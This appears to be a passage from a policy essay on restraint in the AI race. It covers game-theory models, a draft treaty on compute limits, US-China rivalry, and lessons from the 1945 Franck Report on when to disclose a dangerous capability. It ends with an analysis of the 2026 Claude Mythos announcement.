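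Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres can appeal to governments but cannot make them negotiate. The United States and China have taken one small step together. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit AI development, but it gives officials on both sides practice telling each other about failures.

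Polls show public concern about AI development in the United States. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. Eighty percent preferred that the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Five percent wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

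These answers don't amount to support for a treaty. The 64 percent includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept good evidence of safety. Gallup's question mentioned slower development but not the possibility that China would get ahead, and mentioning that might have changed some answers. People can also prefer safety rules in a survey and then vote based on the cost of living. Both polls predate the incidents of summer 2026, so concern may have grown since. They also covered only Americans, and an agreement would depend on Chinese leaders too.

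Experts are worried as well. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Agreeing that the government should have this capacity is easier than agreeing on when to use it.

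### Why racing may not be inevitable

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a careful case for attempting restraint. He argues that if racing is dangerous enough, a country whose rival holds back should want to hold back too. This differs from the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

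In Carlsmith's example, a country that races ahead alone has a 50 percent chance of causing human extinction. The chance is 60 percent if its rival races ahead alone and 10 percent if neither races. To compare the outcomes, suppose the country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40 and a world where neither dominates at 70 (these values are invented). Suppose also that if both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to the country on average.

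| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Country races | 50 | 33 |

The country should do whatever its rival does, because racing scores 33 rather than 16 if the rival races, and holding back scores 63 rather than 50 if the rival holds back. If the rival has the same preferences, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

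Restraint is difficult because the country has to trust its rival to hold back too. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 63p + 16(1 − p) and racing is worth 50p + 33(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 0.57, so the country should hold back only if it is at least 57 percent sure that its rival will. Inspections can provide that confidence. Politicians can destroy it by repeatedly saying that the other side will never stop, which may make the claim come true.

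The result also depends on how large the country believes the danger is. Suppose it thinks the risks of extinction are a tenth as large, at 5, 6 and 1 percent. If the rival holds back, racing is then worth 95 and holding back 69. If the rival races, racing is worth 66 and holding back 38. The country should therefore race in either case. If the rival estimates the risks the same way, they face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and end up with 66 although both would have preferred the 69 they could get by holding back together. Carlsmith acknowledges that one important actor who doubts the danger may be enough to prevent restraint.

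Waiting would do some harm even if nobody cheated, because it would delay safe and very capable AI that might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks each year of delay could easily achieve that for a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

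### Detecting a secret AI project

The most detailed plan for checking compliance is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

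- The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would not.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- The coalition would track new chips from the factory, and intelligence agencies would help find existing ones.
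- It would also ban some research on better training methods.

The rule on chips works like the Acheson-Lilienthal rule on uranium plants. Inspectors who find a large, undeclared group of chips don't have to work out what its owner was planning, because having it is already a violation. Detection is more practical than critics sometimes suggest, because only a few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and big data centres use a lot of power.

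Training methods are much harder to monitor. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. A secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader after about 27 months (8 × log₂(10)). With a hundredth, it would need about 53 months. The estimate is uncertain, and if the halving time is between 5 and 14 months, the first project would need between 17 and 47 months.

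A fixed limit on training would weaken in the same way. If the computation needed for a given result halved every 8 months, then after four years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 64 times as many today. Governments could lower the limit over time, and progress would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that controls on computing power could hold for at least a few years, but doubts that they could last for decades. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so their plan depends much more on policing research. Carlsmith warns that the surveillance needed to be sure nobody was doing forbidden research could become a tool of oppression.

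Inspection might also make a race worse. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model in which countries learn about each other's capabilities. In the model, countries take more risks to win if they learn that they are close, and compete less if they learn that they are far apart. Inspections are therefore safest when a limit is already in force.

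Restarting development would also be difficult, because someone would have to judge whether each new model is safe. A national regulator can do this by inspecting each company's secret methods. An international regulator would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted with those secrets. Carlsmith considers this a serious obstacle, because each government would expect the other to pass anything it learned to a hidden project. A complete halt postpones the problem, but leaves the two countries with no agreed way to end the halt.

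### Rivalry with China

Opponents of restraint argue that an American pause would give China the lead. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Even a pause by both countries would last only a couple of years unless they enforced it on everyone else. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead, but accept this because they think racing is more dangerous.

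Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead over China and use part of it for precautions. The September plan would have the country coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chips and believes the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei estimates that the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Four six-week delays would use up most of a six-month lead if Chinese companies did not slow down too.

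Lifland thinks this is far too little, because making superintelligent AI safe may take many years. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China clearly refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Pausing first gives China a reason to believe the offer, but lets it catch up while the talks continue.

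Export controls on chips make it harder for China to believe an American offer to slow down together. If both countries slow down while the United States keeps the better chips, Chinese officials may think they are agreeing to stay behind. The Soviet Union faced a similar offer in 1946, which would have required it to stop work on an atomic bomb while the Americans kept theirs. But if the United States dropped the controls first, China could accept the chips and then refuse to slow down.

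Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager suggest another kind of bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). In their mathematical model, the leader shares some discoveries, and in return the follower gives up the most dangerous technology. Similarly, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Neither side needs a court to enforce the bargain, because the follower can start racing again if the leader stops sharing.

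When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is very close would rather try to win, and the leader has little reason to offer a follower that is very far behind anything to stop. Nobody knows whether a gap of 6 to 12 months is in the right range. American companies also have less to offer than the leader in the model if Chinese companies can already learn a lot from the outputs of American AI systems. Chinese companies might still value safety techniques, or access to AI systems for medicine and science.

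Hendrycks and colleagues expect the United States and China to deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike. Mazarr would have both countries invest in surviving AI-related disasters and promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but accepts that they trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. This approach could make a race less likely to cause a war, but it would not slow the race.

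### Commercial pressure

Companies have a lot to lose by waiting. Basu reports that in a leaked prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices expect fast growth, and a company that falls behind may struggle to raise money for its next model.

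Amodei replies that careful companies can attract staff and customers, which pushes competitors to copy them. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices won them over, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but points out that Anthropic also speeds up the race by trying to lead it. This kind of competition probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing test results. No company has yet followed Anthropic in delaying a training run to win over recruits.

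A law that made all the American companies wait 90 days would remove much of the financial cost of waiting, because none would lose customers to another American company, though they might lose some to Chinese ones. OpenAI also showed that financial pressure has limits when it postponed its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions".

### Existing capabilities and future ones

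A new international agreement would probably come too late to contain the hacking skills of today's best models. Open-weight models will have these skills between April and July 2027 if they keep trailing the best models by as much as they have recently. Even if governments met Guterres's deadline, they would not have a framework until November 2027, four to seven months later, and they would still have to put it into practice.

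There may be more time to limit capabilities that nobody has yet. A rival can't steal or copy a model before somebody trains it, so the deadline depends on how soon the leading companies do, and they can choose to delay. Limiting further training is therefore more promising than limiting the spread of existing models, though it requires a much larger sacrifice from those companies.

Governments can also prepare before they agree to a treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but want a text ready in case that changes, with stages that build up to the full agreement. Carlsmith thinks political will could appear quickly as AI changes more people's lives. Zaidi and Dafoe found that a spectacular new technology and a sense of international crisis helped to make radical proposals acceptable in the 1940s. A similar crisis over AI might leave governments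 only months to act. If they had already located most of the world's AI chips, they could start enforcing a limit on training soon after agreeing to it.

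## Disclosing early to win agreement, or late to keep the lead

A holder that wants governments to agree on limits can influence their willingness by choosing when and how they learn of the danger. Early disclosure gives them more time to negotiate, but it also reveals to rivals that the capability exists. If the talks fail, the holder has shortened its lead and gained nothing. Scientists on the Manhattan Project set out this choice in June 1945, before the first atomic bomb test.

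### The Franck Report

James Franck, a refugee German physicist, chaired a committee of seven scientists at the project's laboratory in Chicago. Leo Szilard, who had tried to keep fission research secret in 1939, was also a member. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, advised the American government on 11 June, eight weeks before Hiroshima, not to use the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

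- Other countries will have atomic bombs within a few years, however well the United States keeps its secrets.
- Once they do, only international control can protect American cities.
- Countries will accept control only if they trust one another.
- A surprise attack would destroy much of that trust.

The committee thought secrecy would fail because the basic science was already widely known and the project's scientists would scatter to universities after the war. It also thought that buying up the world's uranium would not work, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had large deposits of its own.

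A bigger arsenal would not make the United States safe. American industry could build more and better bombs than any rival, but an enemy that feared being outgunned might attack first, perhaps with bombs it had already hidden in American cities. The only other protection the committee could think of was to spread people and industry so thinly that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking, and it acknowledged the "staggering difficulties" of doing so. International control would also be hard, since inspectors would have to ration uranium ore or account for every pound of it, but the committee thought this could be done.

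The Franck Report's most doubtful claim is that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent a deal. Franck and colleagues reasoned that Soviet leaders would also dread losing Moscow and Leningrad, but a government can fear atomic war and still want its own bomb.

The committee expected a surprise atomic attack to shock even friendly countries. It thought they would find it hard to trust a nation that proposed to abolish a weapon it had secretly built and suddenly used. Army censors later blacked out one sentence so heavily that historians could not read it for decades. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered it from an original copy. It expressed the fear that other nations might "regard us as a nascent Germany", although Wellerstein is not certain of the word "nascent". The censors also cut the passage on why it mattered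 how the world first learned of the bomb, even though that passage contained no technical secrets.

### Two recommendations for two forecasts

What the committee recommended in place of a surprise attack depended on the chances of international control.

If international control was achievable, the committee thought, the United States should demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, the countries allied against Germany and Japan. It could then say that it had such a weapon, had not used it and was ready to give it up under international supervision. The committee did not rule out bombing Japan later if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to Japan.

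If control was unlikely, even a demonstration might be a mistake. The arms race would begin in earnest by the next morning, so the United States should delay it as long as possible. Without a demonstration, other countries would join the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork". The committee hoped that new ways of making bomb fuel would give the United States a substantial stockpile in five or six years.

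Franck and colleagues saw two problems with delay. Congress might not pay for further work on a weapon nobody had seen, and the country would then lose its lead anyway as information leaked out. And if other nations found out that the United States was secretly building up its arsenal, they would trust it less. Franck and colleagues did not say how likely an agreement had to be for a demonstration to be the better choice.

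### The government's reasoning

The Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, had already met on 31 May and rejected a demonstration. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the members discussed the idea over lunch and worried that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. They preferred to bomb a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, without warning.

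Most of those present also wanted to protect the American monopoly for now, though they accepted that it could not last. After meeting industrialists the next day, they estimated that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union. On 6 June Stimson and President Truman agreed that Truman would stall if the Soviets asked about atomic weapons at the coming conference of allied leaders, and that the United States might later trade technical information for concessions. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) lists the concessions they had in mind, including settlements in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria.

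Stimson and Truman hoped to exchange information about the bomb for Soviet concessions, while the Franck committee hoped to earn trust by offering to give up the weapon. An exchange would work only if the Soviet Union could not get the information elsewhere, and its spies were already sending home detailed descriptions of the bomb.

Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the Franck Report to Stimson with a letter warning that a failed demonstration might prolong the war, and that without military use of the bomb the world might never see the need for sacrifices to secure peace. Stimson's office then asked a panel of four physicists for their view. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied on 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that they could suggest no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative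 to military use. But they claimed no special competence in political or military problems.

Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, point out that the Franck committee wanted to show the bomb to America's allies to prepare for arms control. The panel instead considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. A test on an island could fail to end the war and still improve the chances of an agreement with the Soviet Union.

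The four may not have agreed with each other either. A friend of Ernest Lawrence wrote on 9 August that Lawrence had favoured a demonstration and argued with the others about it for around an hour. Lawrence replied that the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes.

The panel did support another form of early disclosure. Compton and colleagues recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking how they could all cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee moved towards this position by advising Truman to inform Stalin at the conference. Burr notes that the committee had discussed the idea favourably because later cooperation on atomic energy would depend on Soviet confidence.

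Truman told Stalin about the weapon at Potsdam in late July, but an essay in The New York Review of Books says there is some doubt whether Stalin understood him. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Truman had told Stalin before using the bomb, as the panel had advised, but far too late for the two governments to discuss how to control it.

### Niels Bohr's case for telling the Soviet Union early

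The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to start much sooner. He learned of the project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, and the next year he began urging the American and British governments to consult their allies about control. In a memorandum of July 1944, he warned that without an agreement "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace" (Bohr, 1950, *Bohr Letter to UN*).

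Bohr thought the need to avoid a shared danger could bring the allies together, and that talking early would build the trust they needed for other problems. Control would also require unusual openness, because no country could feel safe if others might be preparing bombs in secret. A government that hid the project from its allies until the bomb was ready would be a poor advocate for openness. According to another essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr considered very early consultation essential because he knew how secretive the Soviet government was.

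Under this plan, the United States would have told a few Soviet leaders only that it had a bomb project and wanted to discuss control. It could have kept the bomb's design secret until inspectors were in place.

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the suggestion that they prepare for an agreement by telling the world about their atomic research project, which the British code-named "tube alloys" (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

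### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

In July 1945 Compton had scientists at the Chicago laboratory polled on how to use the bomb. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff in the sections that took part.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
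| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Give a public demonstration, but do not use the bomb in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

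People on either side of the argument can cite these figures, because 124 voters (83 percent) chose some kind of demonstration and 131 (87 percent) chose an option that allowed full military use, at least if Japan refused to surrender. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", is also unclear, because it could mean bombing a naval base, a forest or a small city. None of the options mentioned the Soviet Union or international control, so the poll cannot show how many scientists shared the Franck committee's main concern.

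Szilard also organised *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, which he and 69 colleagues signed. The signatories wanted Truman to promise not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They did not ask for a demonstration. They argued that America's lead gave it a duty of restraint, and that a country that set the precedent of using atomic bombs would find it harder to bring them under control. Truman had already left for Europe and never saw the petition.

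### What historians doubt

Historians disagree about whether there was ever a real choice. *The Decision to Use the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2013) summarises J. Samuel Walker's view that Truman hardly made a decision, because everyone took it for granted that the United States would use its bombs. On this view the main aim was to end the war, and greater influence over the Soviet Union was a welcome extra. Other historians, such as Gar Alperovitz, think that influence was the main aim. If Alperovitz is right, officials wanted the effect that the Franck committee was warning them about.

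Many historians also doubt that a demonstration would have led to an agreement. Von Hippel and Yoshida think that Stalin's paranoia might have prevented one even if the demonstration had come with an offer of international control. They add that the taboo against nuclear weapons might have been weaker if the bomb had never been used on a city. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* suggests that the obstacles to agreement would have remained insurmountable, according to a review in Times Higher Education.

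The best evidence for the committee's view is how the Soviet leadership reacted. Holloway, in *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, says Stalin and those around him basically saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. The way the United States revealed the bomb seems to have increased their suspicion. But they might have taken an explosion on an island as a threat too.

The bomb changed American attitudes too. Stimson told a colleague in May that the United States "held all the cards". According to the US government's history on OSTI, the successful test in July hardened Truman's resolve towards the Soviet Union, and Stimson began to doubt that control could work with an autocratic state after he met the Soviets at Potsdam. A holder that waits to negotiate from strength may no longer want to negotiate by then.

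### A small model of the choice

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. An agreement is worth B to the holder. If the holder discloses early and gets no agreement, it loses C because its rivals have been warned. Late disclosure without an agreement has a value of zero. The chance of agreement is p after early disclosure and q after late disclosure.

Early disclosure is then worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, and late disclosure is worth qB. Early disclosure is better when

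p > (qB + C) / (B + C)

Suppose B is 10, C is 2 and q is 10 percent. The threshold is then (1 + 2)/12, or 25 percent. If p is 30 percent, early disclosure is worth 3 − 1.4 = 1.6, compared with 1 for late disclosure. Early disclosure can therefore be the better choice even if it will probably fail, as long as an agreement is valuable enough.

The Franck committee's claims fit this model. The committee thought B was large because only an agreement could protect American cities, and that a surprise attack would make q much lower than p. Historians who consider agreement impossible put both p and q at zero, in which case early disclosure loses C and gains nothing.

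The size of C depends on replication lag. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the 1946 American proposal that preceded the Baruch Plan, accepted that sharing knowledge under international control would bring "acceleration—but only acceleration" of the end of the American monopoly. The holder loses only the months by which disclosure shortens its lead, which cannot exceed the lead itself. Suppose disclosure shortens the lag by a quarter, each lost month adds one sixth of a unit to C, and B and q stay the same.

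| Replication lag without disclosure | Lead lost | C | Chance of agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 12 months | 2 | 25% |
| 24 months | 6 months | 1 | 18% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 0.5 | 14% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 0.17 | 11% |

As the lag approaches zero, the threshold approaches q, which is 10 percent. A holder with almost no lead loses almost nothing by disclosing early, so it should disclose early if that improves the chance of agreement at all.

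A short lag also leaves governments less time, which lowers both p and q, but probably lowers q more. If a holder with a 12-month lead says nothing until the lead is nearly over, there may be no time to agree on anything. With q at zero and C at 0.5, early disclosure needs only a 5 percent chance of success.

A private approach can be worth more than a public demonstration even if it is less likely to produce an agreement, because the holder may lose less if it fails. Suppose a public demonstration has a 20 percent chance of producing an agreement, and the holder would lose 2 if it failed. It is worth 0.4, less than the 1 that the holder gets by waiting. A private approach to one rival government might have only a 15 percent chance, but the holder would lose just 0.5 if it failed, so it is worth about 1.1. Bohr's plan could therefore have been better even if a spectacular explosion would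 have been more persuasive. Soviet espionage strengthens this case, since telling Stalin about the project would have revealed little that he could not already learn from his spies.

The model leaves out defenders, who could do little against an atomic bomb but can do a great deal against a hacking tool. If early warning helps them more than it helps rivals, C is negative. With C at −0.5 and q still at 10 percent, the threshold falls to about 5 percent, so the holder should disclose early even if that makes an agreement somewhat less likely.

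### The value of keeping a choice open

The model so far leaves out one advantage of waiting, which is that the holder may learn something in the meantime. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in 1974, using the example of developing a wild area that nobody could later restore. They showed that even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should be less willing to take an irreversible step now if better information is on its way. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

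Suppose a holder is deciding whether to tell a rival government about a secret capability. Disclosing now is worth 6 if the rival is willing to negotiate and −4 if it is hostile. The holder thinks these are equally likely, so disclosing now is worth 1 on average. In six months, the rival's behaviour will show whether it is willing to negotiate. The holder can then choose to disclose only if the rival is willing, though disclosure will be worth only 5 by then. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average, so the holder should wait.

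But the holder can use this option only while others lack the capability. Suppose that telling the rival is worth nothing once others have it. If others would need 48 months on average to develop it, with a constant monthly chance of success, there is a 12 percent chance that they succeed during the six-month wait.

| Average time until others have the capability | Chance they have it within six months | Value of waiting | Value of telling now |
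|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 12% | 2.2 | 1 |
| 12 months | 39% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 6 months | 63% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 months | 86% | 0.3 | 1 |

Waiting stops being worthwhile when others are about six and a half months away from reproducing the technology. For simplicity, the table keeps the value of telling now at 1, although a shorter lag would change that too. Waiting also has little value if the holder will use up time without learning anything, for example because the rival's intentions will be just as unclear in six months. A holder that wants to wait should be able to say what it expects to learn and by when.

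Silence can also close off choices. After it bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, the United States could no longer reveal the bomb to the world by first consulting its allies. Arrow and Fisher's result favours waiting only when the holder can still choose to disclose or stay silent later. When both disclosure and silence have permanent effects, it favours small steps, such as telling a few officials that a capability exists while keeping the method secret.

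### Collingridge's dilemma

Governments have a similar problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

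In June 1945 the Franck committee proposed a demonstration of the atomic bomb to make the danger obvious while control was still relatively easy. The United States did not yet have a stockpile or a military doctrine built on atomic weapons, but few people understood why the world might need to control them. A year later that need was widely understood, but the United States had a monopoly it did not want to give up, and the Soviet Union was urgently working on its own bomb.

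Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. For example, officials were able to relax the 1970s rules on recombinant DNA within a few years. Giving governments temporary powers over a new AI model would be similarly easy to correct, unlike publishing the model's weights.

The dilemma is weaker when people can test a capability before it spreads. Evaluators can measure how well an unreleased model breaks into simulated networks, so officials don't have to wait for real attacks to learn what it can do. The holder still has to tell officials that the model exists and let evaluators test it.

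### Whether the Mythos announcement created political will

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tests the idea that a warning creates political will. Anthropic described what the model could do and let outsiders test it but did not release it, which the Franck committee would have called a demonstration.

American policy changed soon after the announcement. On 2 June, eight weeks later, the White House issued its executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models. Ten days after that, the Commerce Department restricted access to two newer Anthropic models, and by the end of June the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

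This sequence does not prove that the announcement caused the change. The best evidence that it contributed is that the executive order uses a classified test of hacking ability, the same ability Anthropic had warned about, to decide which models qualify. An order responding to general worries about AI could have used the amount of computing power, as the European Union does, or covered biological weapons.

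But officials had other reasons to act. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public that same spring, and it came close to Mythos Preview on some tests. If Anthropic had said nothing, the government would probably have had to deal with hacking models within weeks anyway. So the announcement may have brought the policy forward a little and made it stricter without being necessary for it. Records of when officials began drafting the order would help settle this. If drafts from before 7 April already contained the hacking test, the public announcement cannot have prompted it, although private briefings might have.

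The link to the later steps is weaker. The Commerce Department acted on a report about a different model's safeguards, while the government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. The April warning may have made officials quicker to believe the report, but they might have acted without the warning.

The announcement also had less effect on legislation. None of that summer's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and the executive order created no power to stop a release. Officials were willing to test models and pressure individual companies, neither of which required a vote in Congress or an agreement with another country.

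A holder cannot control how governments use the political will its warnings create. Anthropic wanted a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe models. Instead, it got a private letter that led it to shut down two of its own models, and some observers blamed its warnings for this. Other companies may conclude that loud warnings hurt business, which would make the next holder less likely to disclose early.

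The Franck committee wanted an agreement between rival powers, and the announcement did very little to produce one. The United States and China had no agreement to limit hacking models by the end of June, and neither signed the Paris Call in November. Twelve weeks is a short time for diplomacy, so this is only weak evidence that warnings cannot help. But it suggests that a holder whose lead lasts a few months can expect a warning to bring domestic oversight sooner than a treaty.

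### Whether it also spurred rivals

The announcement cannot have caused OpenAI to build GPT-5.5. Companies need months to train and test such a model, and GPT-5.5 came out too soon afterwards, so OpenAI must already have been working on it.

Z.ai is a more likely case, since it presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's policy of restricted access. The announcement therefore influenced at least how Z.ai marketed the model, and perhaps how it built and released it. But Z.ai may have marketed the model this way even if it would have built the same one anyway.

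There is no sign that the April announcement greatly sped up open-weight rivals. When evaluators measured their lag in hacking ability later in the year, it was still within the four to seven months that AISI had reported in July. However, the measurements use different tests and are too rough to rule out a gain of a month or so.

The effect is probably small. In 1945 governments outside the project could still doubt that an atomic bomb would work. By April 2026 AI models had been publicly getting better at hacking for more than a year, and rival companies had every reason to expect further progress. They learned from Anthropic's announcement that a large advance had arrived early, but they already knew which direction to work in.

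Anthropic could have followed Bohr's approach more closely by briefing governments and software makers privately and delaying the public announcement. It partly did this, since many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April. Staying quiet longer would have given Z.ai less to respond to. But more than 50 organisations had access, and a leak might have revealed the model without the explanation that Anthropic published with it.
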